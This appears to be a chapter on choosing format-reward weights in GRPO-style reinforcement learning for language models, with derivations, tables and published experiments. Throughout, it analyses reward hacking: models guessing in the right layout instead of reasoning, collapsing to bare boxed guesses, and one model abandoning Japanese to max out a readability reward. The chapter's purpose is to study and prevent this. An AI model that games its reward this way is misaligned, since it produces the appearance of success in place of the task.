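If the total reward is $R = c + wf$, where *c* is the correctness reward and *f* is the format reward, a large weight *w* can give a correctly formatted guess a higher average reward than working the problem out. This threshold depends on how much reasoning improves accuracy and how often it breaks the format. The calculations below use the average reward before GRPO compares outputs within a group.

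### The break-even weight

Suppose a model can answer a problem in two ways. A quick guess always has the right layout but is correct 5% of the time. Long reasoning is correct 25% of the time but has the right layout 70% of the time, since a longer output has more chances to omit a tag or hit the length limit. On average, guessing earns 0.05 + *w* and reasoning earns 0.25 + 0.7*w*. Reasoning gains 0.20 from correctness and loses 0.3*w* from format, so guessing earns more once *w* exceeds 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67.

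In general, the break-even weight is the gain in correctness divided by the loss in compliance:

$$w^* = \frac{c_{\text{reason}} - c_{\text{guess}}}{f_{\text{guess}} - f_{\text{reason}}}$$

Here each *c* is the probability of a correct answer and each *f* is the probability of the right layout. The same formula gives the threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example of a video agent that guessed instead of requesting frames. If reasoning follows the layout as often as guessing does, no format weight favours guessing.

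On a harder problem, guessing might be right 1% of the time and reasoning 3%. Reasoning then adds only 2 percentage points, so the break-even weight falls to 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.07. The table shows the average rewards for both problems.

| *w* | First problem: guess | First problem: reason | Hard problem: guess | Hard problem: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.285 | 0.06 | 0.065 |
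| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.73 |

Even a weight of 0.1 favours guessing on the hard problem. The model receives the format reward on most outputs and the correctness reward on very few, so most of its total reward there comes from format.

The break-even weight also depends on the parser. If the parser can't read an answer outside the layout, and format errors are equally common in right and wrong answers, reasoning earns the correctness reward only 0.7 × 0.25 = 17.5% of the time. The break-even weight then falls to about 0.42 on the first problem and 0.04 on the hard one.

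A stricter format check can also lower it by failing more of the long outputs. One of the restrictive rules that led to early collapse in *PrAg-PO* required fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer, to stop the model from adding gibberish. Based on the formula, one possible reason for the collapse is that a worked solution is more likely than a bare guess to end with a sentence of explanation, and so fail the check.

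Partial credit has the opposite effect. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026), which trains a model to reason about people's emotions, rewards the fraction of required tags and step headings that appear in order. With four headings and four tags, an output that misses one element scores 0.875. If the 30% of reasoning outputs that are badly formatted each miss one element, the average format score falls by only 0.0375, and the break-even weight rises to about 5.3 on the first problem and 0.53 on the hard one.

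### Why hard problems pull the model towards layout

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion in appendix A.5 by working out what training moves the model towards. They give a reward of α for a correct answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else. They assume that every correct answer is also in the right format, so the sum $c + wf$ has α = 1 + *w*, β = *w* and γ = 0.

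They start by splitting the reward into a part for correctness and a part for format:

$$R = \gamma + (\alpha - \beta)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + (\beta - \gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{formatted}]$$

Each bracketed indicator is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. As with the format penalties described earlier, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect training, so only the differences α − β and β − γ matter. Making β negative therefore doesn't by itself stop the model from learning to write wrong answers in the right format.

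Next, they consider a particular piece of reasoning *z*. The model may follow it with various answers, so its average reward, apart from the constant, is:

$$(\alpha - \beta)\,P(\text{correct} \mid z) + (\beta - \gamma)\,P(\text{formatted} \mid z)$$

Training raises the probability of reasoning in proportion to this quantity. Over everything the model might write for the problem, the result is two pulls. One is towards reasoning that leads to correct answers, and its strength is α − β times $P_c$, the model's current chance of answering correctly. The other is towards reasoning that leads to formatted answers, and its strength is β − γ times $P_f$, the current chance of the right format. The distribution that best satisfies both is a weighted mixture:

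$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{(\alpha - \beta)\,P_c\,P(z \mid \text{correct}) + (\beta - \gamma)\,P_f\,P(z \mid \text{formatted})}{(\alpha - \beta)\,P_c + (\beta - \gamma)\,P_f}$$

On a hard problem, $P_c$ is small while $P_f$ may be large, so the format part can dominate. With *w* = 0.1 and $P_f$ = 0.9, format makes up about 15% of the mixture when the model is right half the time, and 90% when it is right 1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model will tend to hack the reward on hard problems where the format is easy to follow.

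A large format share pushes the model towards guessing only when guesses follow the format more often than reasoning does, which is also the condition for a positive break-even weight. If every kind of reasoning is equally likely to end in the right format, the format part of the mixture is the model's current behaviour, so it only slows learning.

The two calculations agree on the worked example. Take the 25% to mean answers that are both correct and formatted, and suppose the model currently guesses half the time. Its overall chance of a correct answer is then 0.15 and its chance of the right format is 0.85. Reasoning produces 83% of the correct outputs but only 41% of the formatted ones. In the mixture, the share of reasoning is:

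$$\frac{0.125 + 0.35w}{0.15 + 0.85w}$$

At *w* = 0.1 this is 68%, so training increases reasoning from its current 50%. At *w* = 1 it is 47.5%, so training reduces reasoning. It is 50% at *w* = 0.67, the break-even weight found above. The same calculation for the hard problem gives a break-even weight of 0.07.

To remove the effect of difficulty, Zhou and colleagues derive a debiased reward, which divides each part by the model's current success rate on it:

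$$R^{\ddagger} = \frac{\alpha - \beta}{P_c}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + \frac{\beta - \gamma}{P_f}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{formatted}]$$

They suggest estimating the two rates from the sampled outputs. The format share of the mixture becomes (β − γ)/(α − γ), which is about 9% for *w* = 0.1 at any problem difficulty. In the worked example, guessing would win only if *w* exceeded about 3.8 on the first problem or 2.8 on the hard one.

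The appendix derives this reward but does not test it, and it could be hard to use. If none of the sampled outputs is correct, the estimate of $P_c$ is zero and only the format reward remains. If one output in sixteen is correct, its correctness reward is multiplied by 16, so one lucky guess or grading error could have a large effect.

### Experiments that vary the weight

*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) compares weights cleanly, although its format reward is for code that runs rather than for tags. It trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to turn written planning problems, such as how much stock to order each week, into a mathematical model and a program that solves it. The format and correctness weights always add up to 1, so the table also gives their ratio, which corresponds to *w*. All five runs started from the same fine-tuned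 model, which solved 34.1% of the test problems.

| Format weight | Correctness weight | Ratio (*w*) | Easy problems (%) | Hard problems (%) | All problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 46.7 | 31.0 | 41.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 61.1 | 33.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 66.7 | 40.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 62.2 | 35.7 | 53.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 53.3 | 38.1 | 48.5 |

The paper attributes the low score at a weight of zero to sparse rewards, and the decline at 0.5 to the model writing simple programs that run instead of working out the problem. The overall pattern is plausible, but the exact peak is uncertain because the two best runs differ by only six problems on a test of 90 easy and 42 hard ones.

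The decline at high weights also doesn't fit the break-even argument very well. That argument predicts the most damage on hard problems, where reasoning gains the least. But when the format weight rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the model solved 12 fewer easy problems and only one fewer hard one. Sampling noise on 42 problems could hide some damage, and the hard test problems may not resemble those that were hard in training. Still, the results show that a high weight can hurt accuracy, but not that guessing on hard problems is the cause.

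The training run with no format reward was scored the same way as one with the gate Verma recommends, because a program that doesn't execute can't produce the right answer. It did worse than all four runs with a positive format weight. At least for this model and task, some reward for format alone was worth the risk of hacking.

*HiPRAG* (2025) varies the format weight for a search agent while keeping the other reward coefficient fixed. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model trained with PPO, must put each reasoning step in its own tags so that a program can judge whether the step needed a search. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 64.1% with a weight of 0.2, 63.2% with 0.4 and 61.2% with 0.6. Accuracy was lower with 0.6 than with 0.2 on every benchmark, but slightly higher with 0.4 than with 0.2 on three.

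The paper suggests that a high weight could reward short, perfectly formatted outputs that skip the search and get the answer wrong. The agent's rate of skipping necessary searches rose from 38.1% to 41.0% at a weight of 0.6, which fits this explanation. At 0.4 the rate was 37.9%, so skipped searches don't explain the smaller loss of accuracy there. There was no run at zero, so the comparison supports keeping the weight low but doesn't show whether a format reward is better than none.

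Jin and colleagues, whose search-agent results appeared earlier, weight correctness by 1 − λ and format by λ, so the ratio of format weight to correctness weight is λ/(1 − λ). When λ exceeds 0.5, a wrong answer in the right format outscores a correct one in the wrong format. They varied λ for the 7B base model with PPO and found that a small value was ineffective and a very large one could lower final performance. Larger values also made the reward converge faster. This is partly expected because the reward includes the format score, which is easier to raise than accuracy.

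They chose λ = 0.4 for the 7B models and 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models, or ratios of about 0.67 and 0.25. Even with a well-chosen weight, the format reward barely improved accuracy in the setting where they tuned the weight, the 7B base model trained with PPO.

Some tasks seem less sensitive to the weight. *MiniOpt* (2026), which trains models to formulate and solve optimization problems, originally gave a reward of 2 for a correct solution, −1.5 for an incorrect one and −2 for an invalid output. Changing these to 2, 0 and −1 raised the ratio of β − γ to α − β, in Zhou and colleagues' terms, from about 0.14 to 0.5, but solving accuracy stayed nearly the same. The average training reward rose noticeably, but only because wrong solutions no longer lost points.

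*CLEAR* (2026) trains a model to understand degraded images and to decide when generating an image would help. It reports that the format reward prevents degenerate outputs early in training but has little influence on final performance. The comparison that comes closest to isolating the format weight raised it from 0.1 to 0.15 and lowered the accuracy weight from 0.65 to 0.60, with the decision weight fixed. Accuracy fell from 70.08% to 69.83% on clean images and from 64.61% to 64.24% on hard ones. These differences are too small to show much about which weight is best. The run with no format reward also dropped the decision reward, yet it stayed within 0.8 points of the best run on both sets, so any early problems had little effect on final accuracy.

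Giving a reward component more weight doesn't guarantee a better score on that component. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models to write process models, which describe a workflow in a formal notation. When syntax made up 60% of the reward, the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another mix of the same quality measures. The paper suggests that the uneven weights made the reward less informative and training less stable. Syntax is a richer measure than the presence of tags, so this result may not apply to an ordinary format reward. Still, it is a reason to check compliance directly instead of assuming that a larger weight will improve it.

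### Weights in published recipes

Many recipes set the weight without comparing alternatives. In *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with the reward $\alpha r_f + r_a$, where $r_f$ is the format reward, $r_a$ is the accuracy reward and $\alpha$ is the format weight (Zhou and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the reward for a correct answer). The table of training settings in *LMM-R1* doesn't include a value for $\alpha$. *Towards Omnidirectional Reasoning with 360-R1* (2025), on answering questions about 360-degree images, compares several weights for reasoning and answers but keeps the format weight at 0.1.

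A signed format reward can have more weight than its size suggests. In *Think before Recommendation*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how many stars a user will give a product. The format reward is 0.5 for the right layout and −0.5 for the wrong one, so a format error lowers the reward by a full point. The answer reward falls from 1 to 0 as the prediction error grows, by 0.25 per star on a five-star scale. A misplaced tag therefore lowers the reward by as much as predicting one star when the user gave five.

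The table compares published weights. The ratio is the most an output can gain from format divided by the most it can gain from correctness.

| Recipe | Format weight | Ratio to correctness | How the developers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Equal to accuracy | 1 | Chosen, with no reported test |
| Kong and colleagues | +0.5 or −0.5 | 1 | Chosen |
| Zhang and colleagues | α | Not stated | Chosen |
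| *Towards Omnidirectional Reasoning with 360-R1* | 0.1 | Varies with the answer weight | Fixed while other weights varied |
| *MindCube* | 1, against 5 for the answer | 0.2 | Tested only against no format reward |
| *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* | 0.4 | 0.4 | Chosen by priority, then compared with other values |
| *CLEAR* | 0.1 | 0.13 | Tested, but other weights changed too |
| Jin and colleagues | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.25 or 0.67 | Tested on one 7B model |
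| *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* | 0.2 | 0.25 | Tested at five values |
| *HiPRAG* | 0.2 | Depends on its other reward terms | Tested at three values |

Developers who tested several weights mostly settled well below equal weighting. But *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* reports that the format collapsed at a weight of 0.1, while weights of 0.7 or more made the outputs rigid. Its format may have needed a higher weight because it requires a different series of headings for each task, which is more demanding than a pair of tags.

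### How the break-even weight changes during training

The break-even weight describes the model at one moment, but its compliance usually improves during training. As long reasoning follows the layout more often, guessing loses its advantage:

| Long outputs in the right layout | Break-even weight, first problem | Break-even weight, hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.2 |
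| 99% | 20 | 2 |

In *HiPRAG*, 96.3% of test outputs had the required format after training. If guesses always followed the format and long reasoning followed it at that rate, the break-even weight would be about 0.54 even if long reasoning improved correctness by only 2 points. A weight that is too high in the first few steps may therefore be safe later in training.

The format reward helps with this, because it also favours well-formatted reasoning over badly formatted reasoning. Even with *w* = 1, reasoning in the right layout earns about 1.25 on the first problem if correctness and format are independent, while a guess earns 1.05. Well-formatted reasoning is the best strategy whenever reasoning improves accuracy at all. However, the model may stop reasoning before it learns to use the right layout, and it would then have few long outputs left to learn from.

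Kong and colleagues may have seen a mild version of this. Their model's average rating error rose during the first 20 training steps, which they attribute to the model pursuing the easier format reward first. The error then fell sharply, and more slowly after that. A second model, first fine-tuned on worked examples, started with higher format scores and had a lower error throughout the 200 steps they plot. This fits the idea that the format reward is most distracting before the model has learned the layout, but they didn't try a smaller weight, and the fine-tuning probably taught the model more than layout.

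The calculation also treats the benefit of reasoning as fixed. Reasoning that adds 2 points today may add 20 after more training, but the current average reward doesn't include that later gain. The calculation also considers one problem at a time, while a model may apply the same habits to many problems. If half the problems gain 20 points from reasoning, half gain 2, and the model can't tell them apart, the average gain is 11 points and the break-even weight is about 0.37. Group normalisation can also cancel much of the weight the designer chose.

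A designer can estimate the break-even weight before training by sampling many outputs for each problem and comparing the accuracy of the short and long ones. The comparison should be made within each problem because models often write more on harder problems, which would otherwise make long outputs look less accurate than they are. Given the experiments above, a ratio between 0.1 and 0.25 is a reasonable starting point, as long as it is well below the estimate for most of the training problems.

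If the estimate is below about 0.05, reducing format errors in long outputs makes more sense than shrinking the weight further. A higher length limit, a more lenient check or partial credit may be enough. During the first 50 steps or so, the designer should also track how many outputs contain long reasoning and how often those outputs pass the format check. If long outputs become rarer before their pass rate improves, the weight is probably too high.

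## What group normalisation does to the weight

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation often changes the format weight that training applies, and on some problems it cancels the weight entirely. The cancellation happens mostly on hard problems, where the break-even weight is already low.

The calculations below use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences from the group mean by the number of outputs in the group. Some software divides by one less than that number, which makes every advantage in a group of 16 about 3% smaller.

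### Groups in which every answer is wrong

Suppose a model writes 16 outputs for a problem, all of them wrong, and eight pass the format check. With the reward $R = c + wf$, eight outputs earn *w* and eight earn 0. The mean is *w*/2 and every reward is *w*/2 away from it, so the standard deviation is also *w*/2. GRPO gives the formatted outputs an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether *w* is 1, 0.1 or 0.001. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the advantages would be +*w*/2 and −*w*/2, or ±0.05 at *w* = 0.1.

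The weight cancels in any group with only two reward levels. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give the general formula. If *K* of the *G* outputs have the higher reward, the advantages are:

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-K}{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{K}{G-K}}$$

The table applies this to 16 wrong answers and compares it with subtracting the mean alone.

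| Formatted outputs | GRPO, formatted | GRPO, unformatted | Mean only (*w* = 0.1), formatted | Mean only (*w* = 0.1), unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.094 | −0.006 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.075 | −0.025 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.025 | −0.075 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.006 | −0.094 |

If all 16 outputs in a group are wrong and only one is correctly formatted, that output gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as the only correct answer among 16 would get from the correctness reward alone. This helps a model that still has to learn the format, because the advantage is just as large when the format reward is tiny, but it also reinforces the output's mistaken reasoning.

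Group normalisation can erase the size of differences in partial credit in the same way. If 15 wrong outputs have all four tags and one has three, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had no tags. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same problem in training recommender models, where a suggestion named by one of 40 people could get the same advantage as one named by all 40. With this kind of fractional reward, a Llama model's training diverged after about 850 steps, but a Qwen model trained normally once the developers also controlled output length. The paper treats the amplification as a worst case, not a typical result.

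The cancellation also changes the earlier break-even calculation. On the hard problem in that example, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer if the model guesses half the time. In those groups, guesses get a higher average advantage because they follow the layout more often, and reducing *w* doesn't help. Averaged over all groups, with *w* close to zero, a guess gets an advantage about 0.5 higher than a reasoned attempt. Under GRPO, no positive weight is safe, even below the 0.07 threshold calculated from average rewards.

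On the easier problem, only about 7% of groups are entirely wrong. A small weight there still leaves reasoning well ahead.

### Groups with both right and wrong answers

The weight has more effect when a group contains a correct answer. Take four outputs, of which one is correct and formatted, two are wrong and formatted, and one is wrong and unformatted:

| Output | Reward, *w* = 1 | Advantage, *w* = 1 | Reward, *w* = 0.1 | Advantage, *w* = 0.1 |
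|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 2 | +1.41 | 1.1 | +1.72 |
| Wrong, formatted (two outputs) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, unformatted | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.72 |

With *w* = 1, the formatted wrong answers receive exactly the group's mean reward, so training does nothing to discourage them. With *w* = 0.1, their advantage is −0.50, close to the −0.58 they would get from correctness alone.

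With a format weight of 0.1, correct formatting raises a wrong answer's advantage by 0.22 in the group that has correct answers. In the group of 16 wrong answers, eight of them correctly formatted, the same weight raises the advantage by 2, about nine times as much.

A reward's influence on the advantage depends on how much the reward varies, as well as on its weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two rewards are unrelated and the group is large, the correlation between either reward and the GRPO advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If 10% of outputs are correct, half are correctly formatted and *w* = 1, the standard deviations are 0.3 for correctness and 0.5 for format. The correlations are about 0.51 and 0.86, so format has more influence even though the weights are equal.

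An extreme case of this imbalance occurred when researchers trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and under GRPO a Llama model eventually stopped writing Japanese characters. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. Format tags can't replace an answer in quite this way, but the example shows that an easy reward can dominate without a large nominal weight.

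### After the model has learned the layout

Once every output in a group has the right layout, the format reward cancels out of the advantages. The logged format reward will stay near its maximum even though it no longer affects training.

The format reward starts to matter again when an output breaks the layout. In a group of 16 wrong outputs, if 15 are formatted, the unformatted one gets an advantage of −3.87 at any positive weight. The effect is smaller if the group has eight correct answers, seven formatted wrong answers and one unformatted wrong answer. At *w* = 0.1, the unformatted answer then gets only −1.17, compared with −0.97 for the other wrong answers.

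A correct answer can also get the large negative advantage. If all 16 outputs are correct and parseable but one lacks its think tags, that output gets −3.87, while a formatted wrong answer in an evenly split group gets −1. Missing a tag on an easy problem can therefore bring a penalty almost four times as large as a wrong answer on a harder one. A gate of the form $c(1 + wf)$ doesn't prevent this, because it still gives correct answers different rewards depending on their format.

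These large values apply to one output, and the update for the whole problem is smaller. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 1 or 0, GRPO scales a problem's update by the standard deviation of those rewards. The scale is 0.5 when half the outputs comply and 0.24 when 15 of 16 do. The same figures apply to an all-wrong group with any *w*, since its advantages are the same as with rewards of 1 or 0. A rare violation therefore produces a smaller update than an even split, but that update depends heavily on a single output. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates disproportionately noisy on problems where rewards barely vary.

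### Removing the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduces Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that problems don't get extra influence merely because their rewards vary little. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss accounts for output length. For a format reward, the main consequence is that *w* keeps its size in every group.

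Li and colleagues calculate how much difference this makes in a simplified setting where the model chooses among three actions. The first always earns an easy auxiliary reward but never the correctness reward. The second earns the correctness reward with probability ρ but never the auxiliary one. The third earns nothing. The table gives the largest auxiliary weight, relative to correctness, at which the model learns to choose the second action.

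| ρ | Without the standard deviation | GRPO, starting with 85% on the correctness action | GRPO, starting with 60% on the auxiliary action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The 0 in the last row means that even a weight of 0.001 was too high. Without the standard deviation, the threshold is ρ, which matches the break-even formula for these two actions. GRPO allows a larger weight when the task is easy, but on hard tasks the threshold depends on what the model already tends to do, and sometimes no weight is safe.

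The two rewards conflict more in this model than in most uses of a format reward, because the action that earns the correctness reward never earns the format reward. In practice, a correct answer can usually include the tags too. But the model does resemble the start of training, when long reasoning often breaks the required format and short guesses don't.

### Normalising each reward separately

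Dividing the combined reward by its standard deviation can also make different groups look the same. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group the total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, although the second group's better output succeeded on both rewards. (They use the sample standard deviation. The population version gives −1 and +1.)

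Their algorithm, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them. For reward *k* and output *j*:

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}, \qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k A_{k,j}$$

The group with totals of 0 and 1 still gets ±0.71, but the group with totals of 0 and 2 now gets ±1.41.

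GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole batch, which contains the outputs for many problems:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{A_j - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second step, applied to the batch, keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. In Liu and colleagues' tests, runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, also normalises each reward separately but has no batch step.

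Normalising each reward separately doesn't preserve every distinction between outputs. Liu and colleagues give an example with three outputs, in which the first two earn only one of two rewards and the third earns only the other. With equal weights, the normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so all three advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO makes them non-zero. If the two rewards are for format and correctness, the model therefore learns nothing from a group of unformatted correct answers and formatted wrong ones.

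GDPO multiplies by $w_k$ after normalising, so a format weight of 0.1 still scales the format advantage in a group where every answer is wrong. The next table compares the methods at that weight, with GDPO's values taken before the batch step.

| Group of 16 | Output | GRPO | Mean only | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, 8 formatted | An unformatted one | −1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| All wrong, 15 formatted | The unformatted one | −3.87 | −0.094 | −0.39 |
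| All wrong, all formatted | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 right and 8 wrong, all formatted | A wrong one | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the format function itself returns 0.1 instead of 1, normalisation removes the factor of 0.1, and format counts as much as correctness. A designer who switches from GRPO to GDPO without changing the reward code can accidentally raise the format weight from 0.1 to 1.

The batch step can also bring back some of the cancellation. Suppose half the outputs in every group are formatted, *w* = 0.1, and format is unrelated to correctness. If half the groups contain both right and wrong answers, the format part of the final advantage is about ±0.14. If only one group in 128 does, as in the earlier cold-start example, it rises to about ±0.75. If none does, it is ±1, the same as under GRPO. GDPO therefore preserves the effect of a small weight only when a reasonable share of groups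 contain both right and wrong answers.

When all the outputs in a group comply with the format, GDPO's format term disappears, as it does under GRPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that answers questions about images, notes that a small constant in the denominator handles this case.

### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues' most relevant experiment here tested GDPO with an actual format reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using 4,000 examples, four outputs per example and 100 training steps. The format reward was 1 if the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched the reference. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function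 Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

GDPO did best on both measures. Its advantage was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 39.20% to 40.87% and correct format from 81.64% to 82.23%. The time GDPO took to learn the format also varied more between runs.

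The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving distinctions between groups. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, and GDPO put the two on the same scale, which probably gave format more weight than it had under GRPO. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would have separated the effect of this extra weight from the effect of preserving distinctions. The rise in accuracy suggests that GDPO did more than increase the weight on format, although better-formatted calls may also be easier for the benchmark to parse.

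GRPO without the standard deviation never learned the format, even though its correctness reward during training ended higher than ordinary GRPO's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the scale of the rewards is another possible reason. When all outputs in a group have the same correctness reward, ordinary GRPO scales any format difference up to the size of a correctness difference, whereas subtracting the mean alone leaves it small compared with the correctness differences in other groups. This would explain slow learning, but not the fall from 4.74% to 0. Training on correctness may have favoured outputs that happened to break the format.

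### Weights compared with conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues also find that lowering the easier reward's weight doesn't always make a model prioritise the harder goal. They recommend making the easier reward conditional, so that the model receives it only if the harder reward reaches a threshold. GDPO then normalises this conditional reward separately.

The GDPO paper tests changes to reward weights and conditions with a length reward, not a format reward. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was trained on mathematics and rewarded for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often outputs exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy on competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of outputs over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

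It's unclear how far this applies to tags. A length limit can prevent a model from finishing a hard problem, while a pair of tags takes up almost no room, so a conditional format reward under GDPO might bring a smaller benefit. In the group of four above, it would equal the correctness reward, with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, so it would only strengthen the existing signal.

### Results against separate normalisation

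In chapter 45 of *What Broke & Why*, Verma reports that normalising the five components of the reward separately did not help the multi-turn search agent described earlier: none of the method's four versions beat the gated reward. This method is also called GDPO, but the name stands for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and Verma distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO.

Verma blames the correlation between the components. A search that finds good evidence also tends to use more resources, so improving one normalised score can lower another, and the updates partly cancel. Verma adds that the gate had already set the weight of behaviour relative to correctness, and that separate normalisation might still work where the components are independent.

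The four failures are less conclusive than they seem. Verma gives no scores for the first two versions, and the third ran out of memory at about step 213. The fourth had learned nothing by about step 250, which Verma attributes to a diluted F1 signal. Treating the components equally could dilute that signal even if they were uncorrelated. Ichihara and colleagues' result implies that each of five uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of only about 0.45 with the combined advantage, so correctness would no longer dominate as it did under the gate.

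Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested several methods under the same conditions. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with a correctness reward and an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives the share of held-out problems solved in at least one of four attempts and the average answer length in tokens.

| Training | 1.7B, solved (%) | 1.7B, length | 4B, solved (%) | 4B, length |
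|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 328 | 63.4 | 310 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 13.8 | 9 | 22.0 | 9 |
| GRPO, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 40 | 21.3 | 9 |
| Dr. GRPO, equal weights | 17.4 | 29 | 21.2 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 9 | 21.7 | 9 |
| GRPO with a gate | 45.3 | 220 | 58.1 | 175 |

With most of the methods, the model ended up giving only a boxed guess, even though short correct solutions existed. The gate, which gave 0.5 for a correct answer and 1 for a correct answer that was also short, kept most of the accuracy. A weight that is safe for one model may fail for another. With an auxiliary reward for negative final answers, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the 4B model but led the 1.7B model to answer almost every problem with a negative number.

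These results don't show that a format reward will cause the same collapse. The brevity reward encourages leaving out reasoning, whereas a format reward encourages tags that can surround reasoning of any length. The two rewards become similar when long outputs often fail the format check. Li and colleagues also didn't test a small weight under GDPO or Dr. GRPO, because they tested MO-GRPO instead of GDPO and used equal weights for Dr. GRPO.

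When each reward is normalised separately, gating can give a correct answer a lower advantage than a wrong answer gets in another group. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, give an example using GDPO with equal weights. In a group of eight correct answers, one with an auxiliary score 0.01 below the others gets an advantage of −2.47 before the batch step. In a group of four wrong answers and four correct ones with full auxiliary scores, each wrong answer gets −1.87. When the team removed the gated auxiliary rewards from a multi-task run, mathematics scores rose by 7.9 points but writing scores fell by 5.3.

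The proposed remedy replaces the auxiliary scores with the closest scores consistent with the order set by correctness. Its default version also gives all fully correct answers the same auxiliary score. That makes sense for trivial differences in length, but it would defeat the purpose of a gated format reward, which is to favour correct answers with tags over correct answers without them.

The three settings differ in what the model must do to earn the second reward. In the tool-calling task, a good call and the right format were compatible, and separate normalisation helped. In Verma's search agent, some of the rewards conflicted with the searching that produced good answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the quickest way to earn the auxiliary reward was to abandon the task. An ordinary format reward is closest to the tool-calling case if long reasoning usually passes the check, and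 closer to the brevity case if it doesn't.

### What to do under each algorithm

With ordinary GRPO, a designer should count the groups in which every answer is wrong, because lowering the format reward's weight has no effect in those groups. If there are many and the model already follows the layout fairly often, the designer can use easier problems, gate the format reward, or discard groups in which every output has the same correctness reward. Some trainers already discard groups with identical rewards, but here the filter must use the correctness reward alone. If it uses the total reward, differences in format will keep the all-wrong groups in training. A model that is still learning the layout may need those groups for a while, so the designer can start discarding them once compliance has risen.

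With Dr. GRPO, the format weight has roughly its stated effect, and the break-even calculation is a reasonable guide. The risk is that the format reward is too weak for the model to learn the format, as in the tool-calling runs. The designer should compare the ranges of the two rewards as well as their coefficients, and raise the format weight if compliance hasn't started to improve early in training.

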